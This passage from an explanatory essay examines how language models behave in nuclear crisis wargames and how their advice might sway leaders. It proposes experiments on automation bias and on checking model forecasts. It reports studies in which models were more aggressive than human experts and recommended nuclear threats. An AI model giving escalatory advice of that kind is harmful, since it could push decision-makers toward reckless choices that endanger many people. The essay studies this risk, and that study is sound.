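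Keay also reports that his human exercises support the finding about when nuclear use begins. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he had already given the models lessons from human exercises. Vaddi notes in ChinaTalk that a game meant to study how to restore peace after nuclear use has to make somebody use a nuclear weapon first. Counts of nuclear strikes across many games are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which games required one.

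Multi-agent experiments in which models play both sides can still test theories without treating the models as substitutes for real governments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, does not mainly aim to show that models behave like human leaders or states.

### Connecting simulations to real advice

Payne's tournament did not compare language models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, when they gave models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. But that game had no nuclear options, and newer models have since replaced both the ones it tested and the three in Payne's tournament.

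Whether a model's advice makes a crisis more or less dangerous depends on what leaders would have done without it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 15 per cent of crises, and leaders follow the model one time in five and their own judgement otherwise. Its advice would raise the rate of threats to 11 per cent if leaders alone would have made them in 10 per cent of crises, but lower it to 27 per cent if they would have made them in 30 per cent. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving their scenarios to experts, and many would have to take part because experts disagree.

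Researchers also need to measure how much the advice changes decisions. Officers and former officials could work through the same crisis, with some receiving options from a model, some from a human staff and some from nobody. Each would write down a first judgement before seeing any advice. The results would show whether automation bias makes people accept a reckless suggestion, and whether they overlook an option because the model left it out. Participants would know that no real cities were at risk, but the experiment would be much closer to a president's situation than a game between two models is.

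Such a test should use the model that officials would use, with the same instructions, documents and software. In the experiments above, a few words affected the results, which suggests that findings for the public version of a model may not apply to the version officials use. Armed forces would probably have to run some of these tests themselves, because outsiders will not see the instructions.

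Forecasts are easier to check, since rival states often hold exercises, test missiles and impose sanctions. Analysts could record a model's forecasts of a rival's next actions and compare them with what happens. A good record would be a reason to take the model's forecasts seriously in ordinary times, but a weaker reason in a severe crisis, when a rival may do something it has never done before.
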